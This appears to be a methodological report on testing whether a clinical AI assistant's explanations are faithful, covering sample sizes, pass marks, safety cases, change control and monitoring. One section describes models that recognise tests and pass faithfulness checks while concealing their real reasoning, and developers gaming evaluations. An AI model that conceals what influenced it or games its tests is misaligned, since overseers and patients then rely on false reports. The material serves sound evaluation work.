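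Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies involving clinicians, 23 of which appeared in 2025, so the field is growing quickly. About two-thirds of the studies had ten clinicians or fewer, and about two-fifths collected opinions without measuring whether explanations changed any diagnosis. Four took place in real or nearly real clinical work, and none of the 51 measured what happened to patients.

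How good explanations look depends heavily on what researchers measure. Trust increased in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and clinicians considered the explanations useful in practice in 20 of 22. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two had good results, two had bad results, one was mixed, and one found no effect. In one of the studies with bad results, clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time even on cases that had been deliberately misclassified. A company's report of high trust may therefore indicate a risk, because clinicians may also trust wrong predictions.

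### Specialists, trainees and patients

Spitzer and colleagues compare different kinds of doctor most directly. Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results both for general radiologists and for specialists working on cases in their own field. Specialists gained about 13 points over having no AI when they saw the reasoning, and 8 when they saw only the answer. The groups overlapped, because a radiologist could name several specialisms. For the generalists, the advantage of reasoning over the answer alone fell just short of statistical significance. Still, these results don't suggest that a company would need a separate reader study for every branch of radiology.

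The benefit of AI help can depend on the user's expertise. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, which combines 12 studies and 67,700 diagnostic evaluations, found that AI help improved accuracy least for dermatologists and most for other clinicians. The result concerns AI help in general, so it can't show who benefits from explanations. But a company that tested only non-specialists could easily overstate the benefit to dermatologists.

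Trust may not vary in the same way as accuracy. *Towards Transparent Healthcare* describes a survey about a tool that explains skin-lesion diagnoses. In the survey, explanations raised trust most among experts in the field, who also tended to trust the model less after it gave wrong advice. If less experienced users don't lower their trust in the same way, a test with experts will understate how often those users follow wrong advice.

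For patients, the evidence is thinner and partly points the other way. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* studied members of the public reading radiology reports. In tasks where both the person's first judgement and the AI's prediction were wrong, seeing the explanation moved people towards the right answer. CORA's physicians usually gave up a right answer when a wrong one seemed well supported, but they were experts who had started out right, while the lay readers in these tasks were already wrong and could only gain by reconsidering.

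Research with the public can't replace research with doctors either. The study that Ud Din and colleagues consider the most rigorous in their review compared counterfactual images with two kinds of heatmap. The counterfactuals did clearly better on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the 118 participants were not medical experts. A radiologist already knows what a healthy lung looks like, so may benefit much less from a counterfactual image that shows one.

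The tested combination should therefore include the user group, which is already part of the context of use. The harder question is how narrowly to define the group. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that researchers should name the audience for an explanation and the decisions it is meant to support. On that basis, patients and clinicians need separate tests because they make different decisions. Emergency consultants and junior doctors make the same decision, so they could take part in one study if the company reports their results separately and includes enough wrong outputs for each group. If junior doctors will use the assistant alone at night, the most important result is how often they, rather than their consultants, reject a wrong diagnosis that comes with a good reason.

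## Designing a test for one model in one use

A study with doctors is the most expensive part of testing an explanation, so it makes sense to weed out bad explanations first. Lago and colleagues, the four FDA researchers, built a framework for medical images around this idea. They published it in January 2026, and it isn't agency policy. A developer tests consistency, then plausibility, then faithfulness, all on images it already has. Only explanations that pass go on to a usefulness study with medical professionals.

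### The framework applied to mammograms

Lago and colleagues tried the first three tests on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. Because the images were synthetic, they knew exactly where each lesion was and could vary the radiation dose without exposing patients. They compared two kinds of heatmap for a model that detects lesions. Ablation CAM removes parts of the model one at a time and measures how much each removal affects the prediction. Eigen CAM highlights the strongest patterns in the model's internal activity, which may not affect the prediction.

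To test consistency, the researchers lowered the dose or rotated the image, then compared the new heatmap with the original. The heatmaps changed noticeably even though the model's accuracy stayed stable. One example used a rotation of 50 degrees, far more than a patient's movement would cause, so a developer should choose changes that occur in the clinic. A changed heatmap may also be faithful, if the model has started using a different part of the image.

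Lago and colleagues measured plausibility by how well each heatmap matched the lesion's location, and Ablation CAM did significantly better than Eigen CAM. To test faithfulness, they blanked out the region each heatmap highlighted most. The model's accuracy fell when they removed Ablation CAM's regions but not when they removed Eigen CAM's, which suggests that the model didn't need the regions Eigen CAM highlighted. They acknowledge that accuracy can also fall for other reasons.

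The demonstration did not include a usefulness study. Because Ablation CAM scored best on both plausibility and faithfulness, the demonstration also can't show what a developer should do when the two conflict.

The developer reports the results on an explainability card. One half describes the explanation method, its software version, the model, the task, the intended audience and any known cases where the method fails. The other half gives the scores. A card therefore comes close to describing a tested combination of method, model and task, and a company that changed the model would need a new card.

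The framework has no pass marks. Lago and colleagues argue that developers must define and justify them separately for each application, task and type of imaging, because consistency may matter most for one product and faithfulness for another. But Löfström and colleagues found no accepted thresholds in the field, so a company can choose a mark that its product will pass.

### Why faithfulness should come before plausibility

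Lago and colleagues test plausibility second because they think an explanation that experts find wrong may offer little insight, even if it reflects the model well. This is risky in their own example, where the classifier used patient information in the image background. A developer could discard its heatmap as implausible without learning that it was faithful.

Something similar happened with COVID-19. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained detectors in the same way as earlier studies and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals, where the detectors lost half of their predictive performance. The heatmaps often highlighted the small markers that label the left or right side of an X-ray. These markers looked different in the images with and without COVID-19. When the researchers swapped the markers between images,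 the predictions shifted significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. A developer who had rejected the heatmaps as implausible would have had no reason to run that experiment. Testing at another hospital might also have missed some shortcuts, such as how patients were positioned, because they existed in the other hospitals' images too.

A plausibility filter can also let bad explanations through. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022) compared 16 heatmap methods for explaining a model that grades brain tumours from MRI scans. Six neurosurgeons, most of them trainees, gave SmoothGrad the highest average rating, 0.7 out of 1. But SmoothGrad scored only 0.03 for faithfulness on synthetic scans, where the researchers knew what the model relied on. That low score isn't conclusive, because SmoothGrad did better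 on a removal test, where it came fourth. The ratings are weak evidence too, because the neurosurgeons barely agreed with each other (0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Jin and colleagues noticed that doctors tended to assume the heatmaps were faithful and accepted or rejected the AI's suggestion based on whether the heatmap looked right. They concluded that faithfulness should come first.

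Testing plausibility early doesn't save much expert time, either. Radiologists have to outline the lesions on real mammograms to test plausibility, but not to run a removal test. Synthetic mammograms already come with the lesion's location.

Plausibility is still worth measuring if the developer measures it separately for right and wrong outputs. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) proves that if explanations are equally convincing in both cases, a person who relies on them can't be more accurate than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. Suppose the assistant is right 80% of the time and a physician 75%, and the physician accepts 60% of the assistant's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The physician's accuracy is then 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 75 = 78%, slightly below the assistant's 80%. Good explanations would be more convincing when the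 assistant was right.

*Towards Transparent AI* (2025) points out that an unreasonable explanation may indicate a flawed model or a flawed explanation method. A developer who has already tested faithfulness has a better idea of which it is. If the explanation is faithful, the developer should investigate the model before anyone uses it.

### A protocol for the emergency assistant

The company selling the emergency assistant should first write down exactly what it will test, including the model version, search tool, instructions, randomness settings, the layout of the reasons on the screen, and who will read them.

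*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing a locked version of a model instead of one that its developer keeps updating. It also suggests starting a new session for each case and choosing settings that reduce randomness. Both suggestions suit a comparison between models better than a test of a product. If the assistant on sale uses settings that allow more randomness, or remembers the previous patient, the company should test it that way.

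If hospitals can also edit the assistant's instructions, testing one wording isn't enough. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) describes a way to estimate from a small number of trials how much a system's performance varies between prompt templates. If performance varies a lot, the company could lock the instructions or test each version it allows.

The company can test faithfulness in two ways. In a cue test, it plants a colleague's guess, such as "query clot", in the triage notes and checks whether the assistant discloses it. In a removal test, it deletes the findings the assistant cited and compares the effect with that of random deletions. Clinicians should also look for misleading explanations. The company has to define these beforehand, for example as explanations that cite a finding the patient doesn't have or leave out a planted guess that changed the diagnosis. The last test is a reader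 study in which some physicians see only the assistant's answer.

Checking whether other models produce the same reasons would be cheaper, but DFKI, a German AI research centre, warns that agreement between models is not a reliable sign of quality.

### Setting the pass marks

McKinney and colleagues advise researchers to set their endpoints in a written protocol before the study. A company should likewise set its pass marks in writing before the test. Otherwise it can see a score of 72% and then set the pass mark at 70%.

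A sensible pass mark depends on how much harm a failure would do and how often it would happen. Suppose the company proposes that the assistant must disclose at least 75% of the guesses it copies. An emergency department has 20,000 visits a year, and a colleague's guess appears in the notes for 2,000 of them. If the guess changes the assistant's diagnosis in 5% of those cases, there are 100 copied guesses a year, and the pass mark allows up to 25 of them to go undisclosed. A hospital might accept this if physicians usually read the notes themselves, but 25 may be far too many if they don't.

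The same calculation shows that the company can reduce the harm by making the assistant either disclose more of the guesses it copies or copy fewer. A pass mark based only on disclosure doesn't count the second improvement, so the company should report both the disclosure rate and the copying rate.

### How many cases are enough

For a rate such as the share of copied guesses that the assistant discloses, a standard formula gives the number of cases needed for a 95% confidence interval:

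cases = 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ margin²

If the company expects a rate near 80% and wants to know it to within 5 points, it needs 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05² = 246 cases. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would take four times as many.

In a cue test, a record counts as a case only if the planted guess changes the diagnosis. If that happens in one record out of five, the company has to run 1,230 records to get 246 cases. This takes little computing time but may use up a small hospital's supply of suitable records.

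A company should also use enough cases that a good assistant is unlikely to fail by chance. Suppose that to pass, the whole confidence interval must lie above 75%. With 246 cases, the measured rate would have to be above about 80%, so an assistant that really discloses 80% of copied guesses would fail about half the time. To give that assistant an 80% chance of passing, the company would need about 500 cases.

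The calculation is different for misleading explanations, because the company hopes to find none. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if clinicians check 300 cases and find no misleading explanations, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The company can estimate this upper limit quickly by dividing 3 by the number of cases.

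A limit of 1% still allows up to 200 misleading explanations a year in a department with 20,000 visits. To show that there are fewer than 20, clinicians would have to check about 3,000 cases without finding any. One misleading explanation in the original 300 cases would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%. Tests before deployment therefore can't easily rule out rare failures, even serious ones, so the company would have to keep looking for them afterwards.

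Running the same case many times doesn't make up for having too few cases. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks, each run 20 times. If a tester treats the 400 runs as separate cases, the margin of error appears to be about 5 points, as good as a test with 246 cases. The correct margin is about 14 points, because the tester has still seen only 20 tasks.

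Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a language model's explanations can vary between runs on the same input, so a single run isn't definitive evidence of faithfulness. *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) ran each case three times and scored the consensus answer. The emergency assistant's maker shouldn't score a consensus unless the product also produces one, because a physician who sees only one explanation may get one that differs from the consensus.

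### Choosing the cases

The simplest way to get a realistic sample is to take every eligible patient over some period. McKinney and colleagues recommend such consecutive cases because they include ambiguous patients as well as textbook ones. But a consecutive sample includes few patients with rare conditions. If a tear in the aorta accounts for 1 in 200 visits, 246 consecutive visits would include about one such patient, with a 29% chance of including none.

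The company should therefore add rare, dangerous conditions from older records and report their results separately. Suppose the assistant discloses 82% of copied guesses in 246 ordinary cases but only 55% in 60 cases of aortic tears. Pooling the two sets gives 77%, which is wrong for both. Weighting the two rates by how common each kind of case is gives a figure very close to 82%, which is correct for the department as a whole but hides the lower rate for aortic tears.

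The company should also choose subgroups in advance, as McKinney and colleagues suggest, by age, sex, race and ethnicity. It should add clinical features too, because Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that language models can react to tiny changes in wording, and departments record the same symptom in different ways.

Scores from small subgroups can be misleadingly high or low. If the assistant discloses the guess in all 20 cases from one subgroup, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that such formulas usually make error bars much too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred cases. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, gives a range of 84% to 100% for the true rate.

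The lowest score among many subgroups will also tend to be below that subgroup's true rate. If the true rate is 80% in all eight subgroups and each has 30 cases, the worst subgroup will typically score about 70% by chance alone. A regulator who failed every product with a subgroup below 75% would reject many good ones. It would be fairer to publish the worst result with its interval and require a second test of that subgroup with new cases. The company shouldn't be allowed to merge that subgroup with another after seeing the score.

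### Twelve combinations

Suppose the company wants to sell the assistant for chest pain, breathlessness, abdominal pain and headache, and the users will be consultants, junior doctors and triage nurses. Four clinical tasks and three user groups make 12 combinations, so at 246 cases each, the company needs 2,952 cases.

The company can cut this number without any statistics if all three groups see the same reasons. Whether a reason is faithful doesn't depend on who reads it, so the company needs only one faithfulness test per clinical task, or 984 cases in total. It would still need reader studies with each user group. If the nurses got a shortened version, it would need its own faithfulness test, because shortening could remove the disclosure of a copied guess.

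The company could also pool results. The crudest way is to spread 246 cases over all 12 combinations and report one average, which assumes that the assistant is equally good in each. If it discloses 83% of copied guesses in 11 combinations and 47% in the twelfth, the average is 80%, and only about 20 cases come from the bad combination. That average is of little help to a nurse who uses the assistant only for headaches. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) distinguishes between estimating an average over a stated mix of conditions and giving a guarantee for each condition.

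With partial pooling, the company estimates the rate for each combination as a weighted average of that combination's own score and the overall average. The overall average gets more weight when the combinations differ less. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) illustrates the benefit with a simulated comparison of two models on three tasks, one of which had few questions. An ordinary confidence interval missed a real difference between the models, and partial pooling reduced the noise from the small task.

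The savings depend on how much the true rates vary between combinations. The table gives the number of cases needed to keep the margin at 5 points, assuming the company already knows the overall average and how much the rates vary.

| Standard deviation of the true rates | Cases per combination | Cases for all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 246 | 2,952 |
| 10 points | 230 | 2,760 |
| 5 points | 182 | 2,184 |
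| 3 points | 69 | 828 |

Partial pooling saves a lot of testing only when the combinations are very similar, and nobody has measured how similar they are in medicine. The company could run a pilot to find out. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) takes this approach to repeated runs of a model, using a fixed-size pilot to guide how it distributes the remaining runs.

Pooling can hide the failures that the test should find if the combinations are less similar than the company assumed. With an assumed standard deviation of 3 points between combinations and 69 cases in each, a combination's own score gets a weight of 28%. If the assistant scored 50% on headache cases read by nurses and the overall average was 80%, the pooled estimate would be 0.28 × 50 + 0.72 × 80 = 72%. The company should always publish the unpooled score as well, and run a full test wherever the two scores are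 far apart.

The company could instead start with the three combinations where a misleading reason would do the most harm, testing 246 cases in each, and then test 60 in each of the other nine. That takes 1,278 cases, less than half the original number, but the margin for the other nine is about 10 points. If the assistant fails in one of the first three, the company can fix it before testing the rest.

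This plan assumes that someone can tell in advance which combinations are risky. The harm an error would do is fairly easy to judge, since a missed clot is worse than a missed muscle strain, but it is much harder to guess where explanations will be unfaithful, as the unexpected result for radiation therapy in the study by Mayne and colleagues showed. The 60 cases in each of the other combinations are meant to catch large surprises of this kind and won't catch small ones.

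### The cost of expert judgement

Clinicians' time will probably cost more than computing. If two doctors each spend ten minutes on every one of the 2,952 cases, the work takes 984 hours, or about $148,000 at $150 an hour. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of explainable AI in medical imaging, recommends at least two doctors for checking the plausibility of explanations in high-stakes diagnosis. In the reader study for *PsychBench* (2025), a test of language models in psychiatry, six psychiatrists reviewed each set of ten cases. Using six doctors per case here would triple the hours and the cost.

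The company can spend less by using clinicians only where it needs them. A computer can run the cue and removal tests, and clinicians need only check a sample of the edited records to make sure they still make sense. Clinicians should spend most of their hours judging whether explanations are misleading, because that takes medical knowledge.

A language model could also do some of the judging, but the evidence on how well this works is mixed. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) tested models on clinical questions that guidelines don't cover, and reported a 95% interval of 85.6% to 96.9% for agreement between the model judge and experts. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had several models judge medical chatbots' answers and found that average agreement among the judges was only 0.118, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.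 The two results don't contradict each other, because the second measures agreement between models rather than with experts, but it means a company can't use just any model as the judge.

The safest approach is to have the judge grade everything, have clinicians grade a random sample, and correct the judge's score by the average difference on that sample. For example, if the judge passes 85% of all explanations, but its pass rate on the sample is 6 points higher than the clinicians', the corrected figure is 79%. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) extends this method to many tasks at once. The extended method uses similarities between tasks to improve precision, but its error bars remain valid even when the tasks differ, which is a clear advantage over partial pooling.

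How much the judge reduces the clinicians' grading depends on how often it disagrees with them. Suppose the judge grades 2,000 explanations and the target is still a margin of 5 points. If the judge disagrees with the clinicians 5% of the time, they need to grade about 90 cases instead of 246. With 10% disagreement they need to grade about 175. With 20% they need to grade about 350, so the simple version of the correction would take more work than ignoring the judge.

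### Leaked tests and models that recognise them

A test is worth little if the model was trained on its cases. McKinney and colleagues warn that published case reports and public benchmarks may end up in training data, so the company should use unpublished records, preferably from after the model's training ended. It should also hide some records from its own engineers, who could otherwise adjust the assistant's instructions until it did well on those particular patients.

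Information can also leak within a record. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a model that has to identify sepsis from notes that already mention antibiotics. The emergency assistant's search tool makes this more likely. If the tool can find a scan report from two hours after the patient arrived, the assistant may base its diagnosis on the report, and the test will reveal little about its reasons when no scan exists yet. The tester has to cut off the record at the moment the physician would have asked for help.

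A company can also pass by repeating the test often enough. If the assistant's true rate is exactly at the pass mark, it has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck on one attempt. Over ten attempts on new samples, the chance of at least one pass rises to 22%. The company should register each attempt in advance and report all of them.

Models that recognise a test are harder to deal with. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that artificial inputs may contain hidden patterns that a language model can exploit to pass a faithfulness test without revealing its true reasoning. A planted "query clot" might stand out because it doesn't fit the rest of the note. A developer could even train a model to disclose the usual kinds of planted hints, and the model might still conceal less obvious influences on its diagnoses.

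One remedy is to use guesses that colleagues really wrote. The tester finds triage notes that contain a guess, runs the assistant on the full record, then deletes the guess and runs it again. If the diagnosis changes, the guess probably influenced it, and the tester checks whether the original explanation mentioned the guess. The record used for that explanation is unedited, so it contains no sign of a test. The tester still needs to compare the results with those from random deletions.

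The company could collect these records during a silent trial, in which the assistant runs on current patients but physicians don't see its output. If the assistant disclosed 80% of planted guesses but only 50% of real ones, the company should report the 50% figure.

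## Keeping the evidence valid after deployment

When the emergency assistant passes its tests, the company knows how one version performed on one set of records. Six months later, the model, its instructions or the hospital's patients may have changed, and someone has to decide whether the results still apply. That decision is easier if the company wrote down beforehand what each result was meant to support and what would make it out of date.

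### A safety case for the assistant

Engineers in dangerous industries put this reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The UK requires one for nuclear energy, for example. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) defines a safety case as a justification of safety "for a given application in a defined operating environment". A safety case for software used in an emergency department therefore doesn't cover the same software in a memory clinic.

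The company starts with a main claim and splits it into smaller claims until a test result can support each one. For the assistant, the main claim might be that emergency physicians at one hospital can safely use its reasons when deciding whether to accept its diagnosis for an adult with chest pain. The context is the exact model version, instructions, search tool and screen layout. Four smaller claims could support the main one:

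| Claim | Evidence | The claim lapses if |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant usually discloses a colleague's guess that changed its diagnosis | Cue test on emergency records, and real guesses from the silent trial | The model, instructions or search tool change |
| Misleading explanations are rare | Clinicians' review of 300 explanations | Any of those change, or the patients or records do |
| The reasons don't make physicians accept more wrong diagnoses | Reader study that includes a group without the reasons | The users, the screen layout or the assistant's accuracy change |
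| The hospital will notice if the first three claims stop being true | Monitoring plan with a named person in charge | The monitoring stops |

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a category for claims that hold only under stated constraints, and all four belong in it.

Now suppose the company ran the cue test on its previous model. The result supports a claim about that model, so the argument must also assume that the new model discloses guesses about as often as the old one. Nothing supports this assumption, and *Lie to Me* provides evidence against it, since even two models from the same developer differed by 17 points on average. The third claim also has weaker support if the physicians in the reader study read the old model's reasons. Accuracy tests on the new model would still be valid, so the hospital might be able to use the new model's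 diagnoses with the reasons hidden.

This gap is easy to miss because "faithfulness: 80%" looks the same whichever model it describes. Every result in a safety case should therefore name the model version that produced it.

Explanations can also enter a safety case as evidence about the model itself. Researchers at the University of York used them this way in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021), in a safety argument for a system that helps doctors decide when to take patients off a ventilator. They concluded that explainability can't assure safety by itself, and noted that researchers had not agreed on how to evaluate explanations. They also advised developers to generate new explanations whenever they update a model. This is necessary, but the new explanations may not be faithful, because the method's settings may suit the old model and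 not the new one, as Müller and colleagues found with their small networks.

### The NHS proposal

England's National Health Service (NHS) has two safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy the software. Both require a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and how the organisation controls it, and a clinical safety case. Neither specifies what evidence to give about an AI model's reasoning. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposed adding explanations at five checkpoints, using documents that the standards already require:

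| Checkpoint | Evidence from explanations | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Which features the model relies on overall, and signs of bias | Hazard log |
| Validation | Explanations of single cases, compared with clinical expectations | Risk management file |
| Clinical evaluation | Clinicians' review of whether they can use the explanations | Clinical evaluation report |
| Risk control | Summary linking the findings to the remaining risks | Clinical safety case |
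| Surveillance after release | Changes in the explanations over time | Surveillance plan and reports |

Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, illustrates the checkpoints with a simulated early-warning system for sepsis. SHAP scores suggest the model relies too heavily on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate, so it might miss patients with unusual symptoms. The team records this as a hazard, adds data and retrains the model. The new SHAP scores look more balanced, and LIME explanations of individual predictions match what clinicians would expect. The team adds these results to the safety case and plans regular checks for changes.

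The proposal lists acceptable methods, including SHAP, LIME, heatmaps, attention and summaries of a model's chain of thought, but it doesn't require anyone to show that they are faithful to the specific model. Gigiu acknowledges the problem and calls explanations "corroborative rather than conclusive", to be used alongside tests of performance and bias. But the same paper also calls them "core safety evidence rather than supplementary material". It recommends measuring how stable explanations are, but a stable explanation can still be unfaithful.

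In the sepsis example, if the new SHAP scores describe the retrained model badly, the team will record the hazard as reduced while the model keeps missing the same patients. LIME's agreement with clinicians is evidence only that its explanations are plausible. The team also uses partial dependence plots, which show how the predicted risk changes on average as one measurement varies. These are better evidence because they come from changing the model's input, but an average can hide what happens to unusual patients. To check directly whether the hazard has fallen, the team could count the missed patients with unusual symptoms before and after retraining.

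The validation checkpoint mentions "sensitivity and counterfactual checks", which could serve as a faithfulness test if the team used them to check the explanations. A small amendment would make this explicit by requiring a faithfulness result for the same model version before any explanation counts as evidence in the hazard log or safety case. Nobody has tried the framework in a working NHS service, and Gigiu suggests starting with lower-risk uses, such as help with clinical documents.

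### When to test again

In *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, Kelly proposes retesting a medical model every year, after every update, and whenever the patient population changes. These retests concern predictive accuracy and how well the model signals its uncertainty. Explanations also need retesting after some changes that affect neither.

Gigiu warns that editing a language model's instructions can change its reasons without changing its apparent accuracy. If the company tells the assistant to keep its reasons to two sentences, the assistant may give the same diagnoses but omit the sentence disclosing a colleague's guess. The company should rerun the cue and removal tests after any such edit. It needs a new reader study only if the reasons look noticeably different to physicians.

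Records differ between hospitals. Harvey (2026) notes in *Sharp focus* that a model's performance can decline at a new hospital and that the decline can go unnoticed for months. Explanations can also fail there. Nurses at the first hospital may write "query clot" and nurses at the second "?PE" (pulmonary embolism), and the assistant may disclose one and not the other. The second hospital may also have no scanner at night, so more of its records will have missing results. The company should run a smaller version of the original test on the new hospital's records, with guesses worded the way that hospital's staff write them.

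The mix of patients can change even when the hospital stays the same. If a nearby maternity unit closes, the emergency department will see more pregnant women, who are often breathless with a fast pulse for harmless reasons. An explanation that cites those two findings as evidence of a clot is then more likely to mislead. The safety case should set a numerical threshold for retesting, because "a change in patient mix" is too vague to trigger a test. For example, the company might retest when a group that made up less than 5% of the test cases exceeds 10% of visits.

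Changes by a supplier are the hardest to detect. If the assistant uses a model hosted on the supplier's servers, the supplier may alter it without notice. One defence is to run the same 50 records every week and compare the diagnoses with stored ones. Suppose random variation normally changes about three diagnoses. If the company investigates whenever eight or more change, it will get a false alarm about once every two years. An altered model that gives a different diagnosis in a fifth of cases would have about an 80% chance of triggering the alarm on the first run.

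Some of the 50 records should contain planted guesses, because a supplier's change might affect the model's reasons without affecting its diagnoses. The company's contract should also fix the model version, require notice of any change and keep the old version available during retesting.

Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions shouldn't require as much retesting as replacing the model. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) discusses an FDA proposal to grade the risk of devices by how independently they act and how much a wrong output would matter. The assistant leaves the decision to a physician, but a missed clot can kill, so even a small edit to its instructions should trigger at least the automated tests.

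### Change control plans

A company that updates its model every few months can't easily wait for a regulator's approval each time. In a change control plan, the company and the regulator agree in advance which model changes are allowed and what retesting each one needs. In the United States, the FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the company can then make the listed changes without a new application. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is not legally binding. An international forum of device regulators has also issued guidance on such plans for software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026).

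The plan has three parts. The first describes each change. The second is a protocol for making and testing the changes, which covers data, retraining, performance tests and how the company will release updates and inform users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the company retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the share of real emergencies it detects stays within a set margin of what the original device detected. If the new version passes, the company can release it. In a second scenario, the retrained model can predict instability before it begins. The company wants to advertise this, but the plan didn't cover it, so the company has to apply again.

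The assistant's maker could write a similar plan that allows a switch to a named new model if diagnostic accuracy improves and the number of undisclosed guesses stays within a set margin. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the company can test, so "any future model from our supplier" would probably be too vague, and an unannounced change by the supplier would almost certainly not qualify. The plan would not cover a move to a memory clinic either, because the changes must stay within the device's intended use.

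The FDA leaves the choice of performance measures to the company, so a plan could cover accuracy but not explanations. The company might then release a more accurate model whose explanations leave out more of the reasons for its outputs, without breaking the plan. A regulator could prevent this by requiring at least one measure of faithfulness in the plan for any product that shows explanations.

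A company that fails its own test must record the failure and hold back the change. It may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Retesting is reasonable if a file was corrupted, but a company with a deadline has an incentive to find such a cause, so it should report both attempts.

### A short bridging test

A bridging test compares the old and new versions on the same cases. In a safety case, it supports the comparative argument that the old version was acceptable and the new one is not worse by more than a stated margin.

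The disclosure rate doesn't reflect how many guesses each version copies. A better measure for comparing versions is therefore the share of all records in which a guess changed the diagnosis and the explanation didn't mention it.

Suppose the company plants guesses in 1,230 records, the number that produced 246 copied guesses in the previous section, and runs both versions on all of them:

| | New version hides a guess | New version doesn't |
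|---|---|---|
| Old version hides a guess | 30 | 19 |
| Old version doesn't | 25 | 1,156 |

The old version hid a guess in 49 records (4.0%) and the new version in 55 (4.5%). The 30 records where both failed and the 1,156 where neither did don't affect the difference, which depends only on the 25 and the 19:

difference = (25 − 19) ÷ 1,230 = 0.5 points

margin of error = 1.96 × √(25 + 19 − (25 − 19)² ÷ 1,230) ÷ 1,230 = 1.1 points

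The new version could therefore be anywhere from 0.6 points better to 1.5 points worse. If the company had set a limit of 2 points worse before the test, the new version would pass. If each version had been tested on a separate set of 1,230 records, with the same two rates, the new version could have been up to 2.1 points worse, and it would have failed. Testing both versions on the same records is more precise because neither gets an easier set.

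To justify the limit, the company has to estimate how many patients it would affect. In the earlier examples, a guess changed the diagnosis in 20% of test records but only 5% of real cases, so 2 points in the test correspond to about 0.5 points in practice. If 2,000 visits a year have a colleague's guess in the notes, about 10 more of them would have a diagnosis changed by a guess that the explanation doesn't disclose.

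The company should also run the old version twice on the same records. If the two runs give different diagnoses for 6% of records, and the old and new versions differ on 8%, most of the apparent change is random. Clinicians can then focus on records where the diagnosis stayed the same but the reasons changed, and on a separate set of rare, dangerous conditions.

Small declines can add up. If the share of records with hidden guesses rises by 0.5 percentage points with each update, every update may pass a comparison with the previous version, but after six updates the share will have risen from 4% to 7%. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. In this example, the comparison with the original would probably stop the second update.

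Reusing the same records also has a drawback, because engineers gradually learn which ones cause trouble. The company could replace a third of the records each time and run both the old and new versions on the replacements. This requires access to the old version, which is another reason to have the supplier keep it available.

If the new version fails, the company should keep the old one or test the new one in full as a new combination. A bridging test can't replace a reader study when the format of the reasons changes, or a local test when the assistant moves to a new hospital.

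### Monitoring explanations in use

A hospital can automatically check, for every patient, whether each finding the assistant cites appears in the record. This catches invented findings but not unfaithful reasons, because a cited finding can be real without having influenced the assistant's guess. To monitor faithfulness, the hospital can repeat the silent trial's test of real guesses every week on a sample of new records.

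Gigiu recommends watching for changes in which features the explanations emphasise. Suppose the share of explanations that cite low oxygen rises from 30% to 45% in January. The assistant may have changed, or influenza may have brought in more patients with low oxygen. If the explanations for the 50 fixed records haven't changed, the rise is probably due to a change in the patients.

Clinicians still have to read some explanations, and rare problems take time to show. Suppose they review 25 randomly chosen explanations a week, and the rate of misleading ones rises from 0.5% to 2%. Over three months they would expect to find six or seven instead of one or two, but they would learn almost nothing from a single week. They would find problems sooner by reviewing every case where the diagnosis later proved wrong, but they couldn't use those cases to estimate the overall rate.

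The hospital should decide in advance what to do when a result crosses a limit. Kelly's options include finding the cause, retraining the model and suspending it. The FDA also asks companies whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version. With explanations, the hospital can also take the milder step of hiding the reasons while still showing the diagnosis. The reader study included physicians who saw only the diagnosis, so the hospital already has some idea of how well that works.

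### Who should do the testing

Under Kelly's proposal, the developer produces the evidence, and the hospital's governance team and clinical safety officer verify it. This division of work makes sense for a large hospital, but a small one may lack the staff and records to repeat a faithfulness test. An accredited laboratory could repeat the test once for many hospitals.

| Tester | Main work | Access needed |
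|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full test before release, and a bridging test for each update | Every version, the instructions, the search tool and usage logs |
| Hospital | Local test and monitoring | The product as physicians see it, its version number, and a test copy that accepts edited records |
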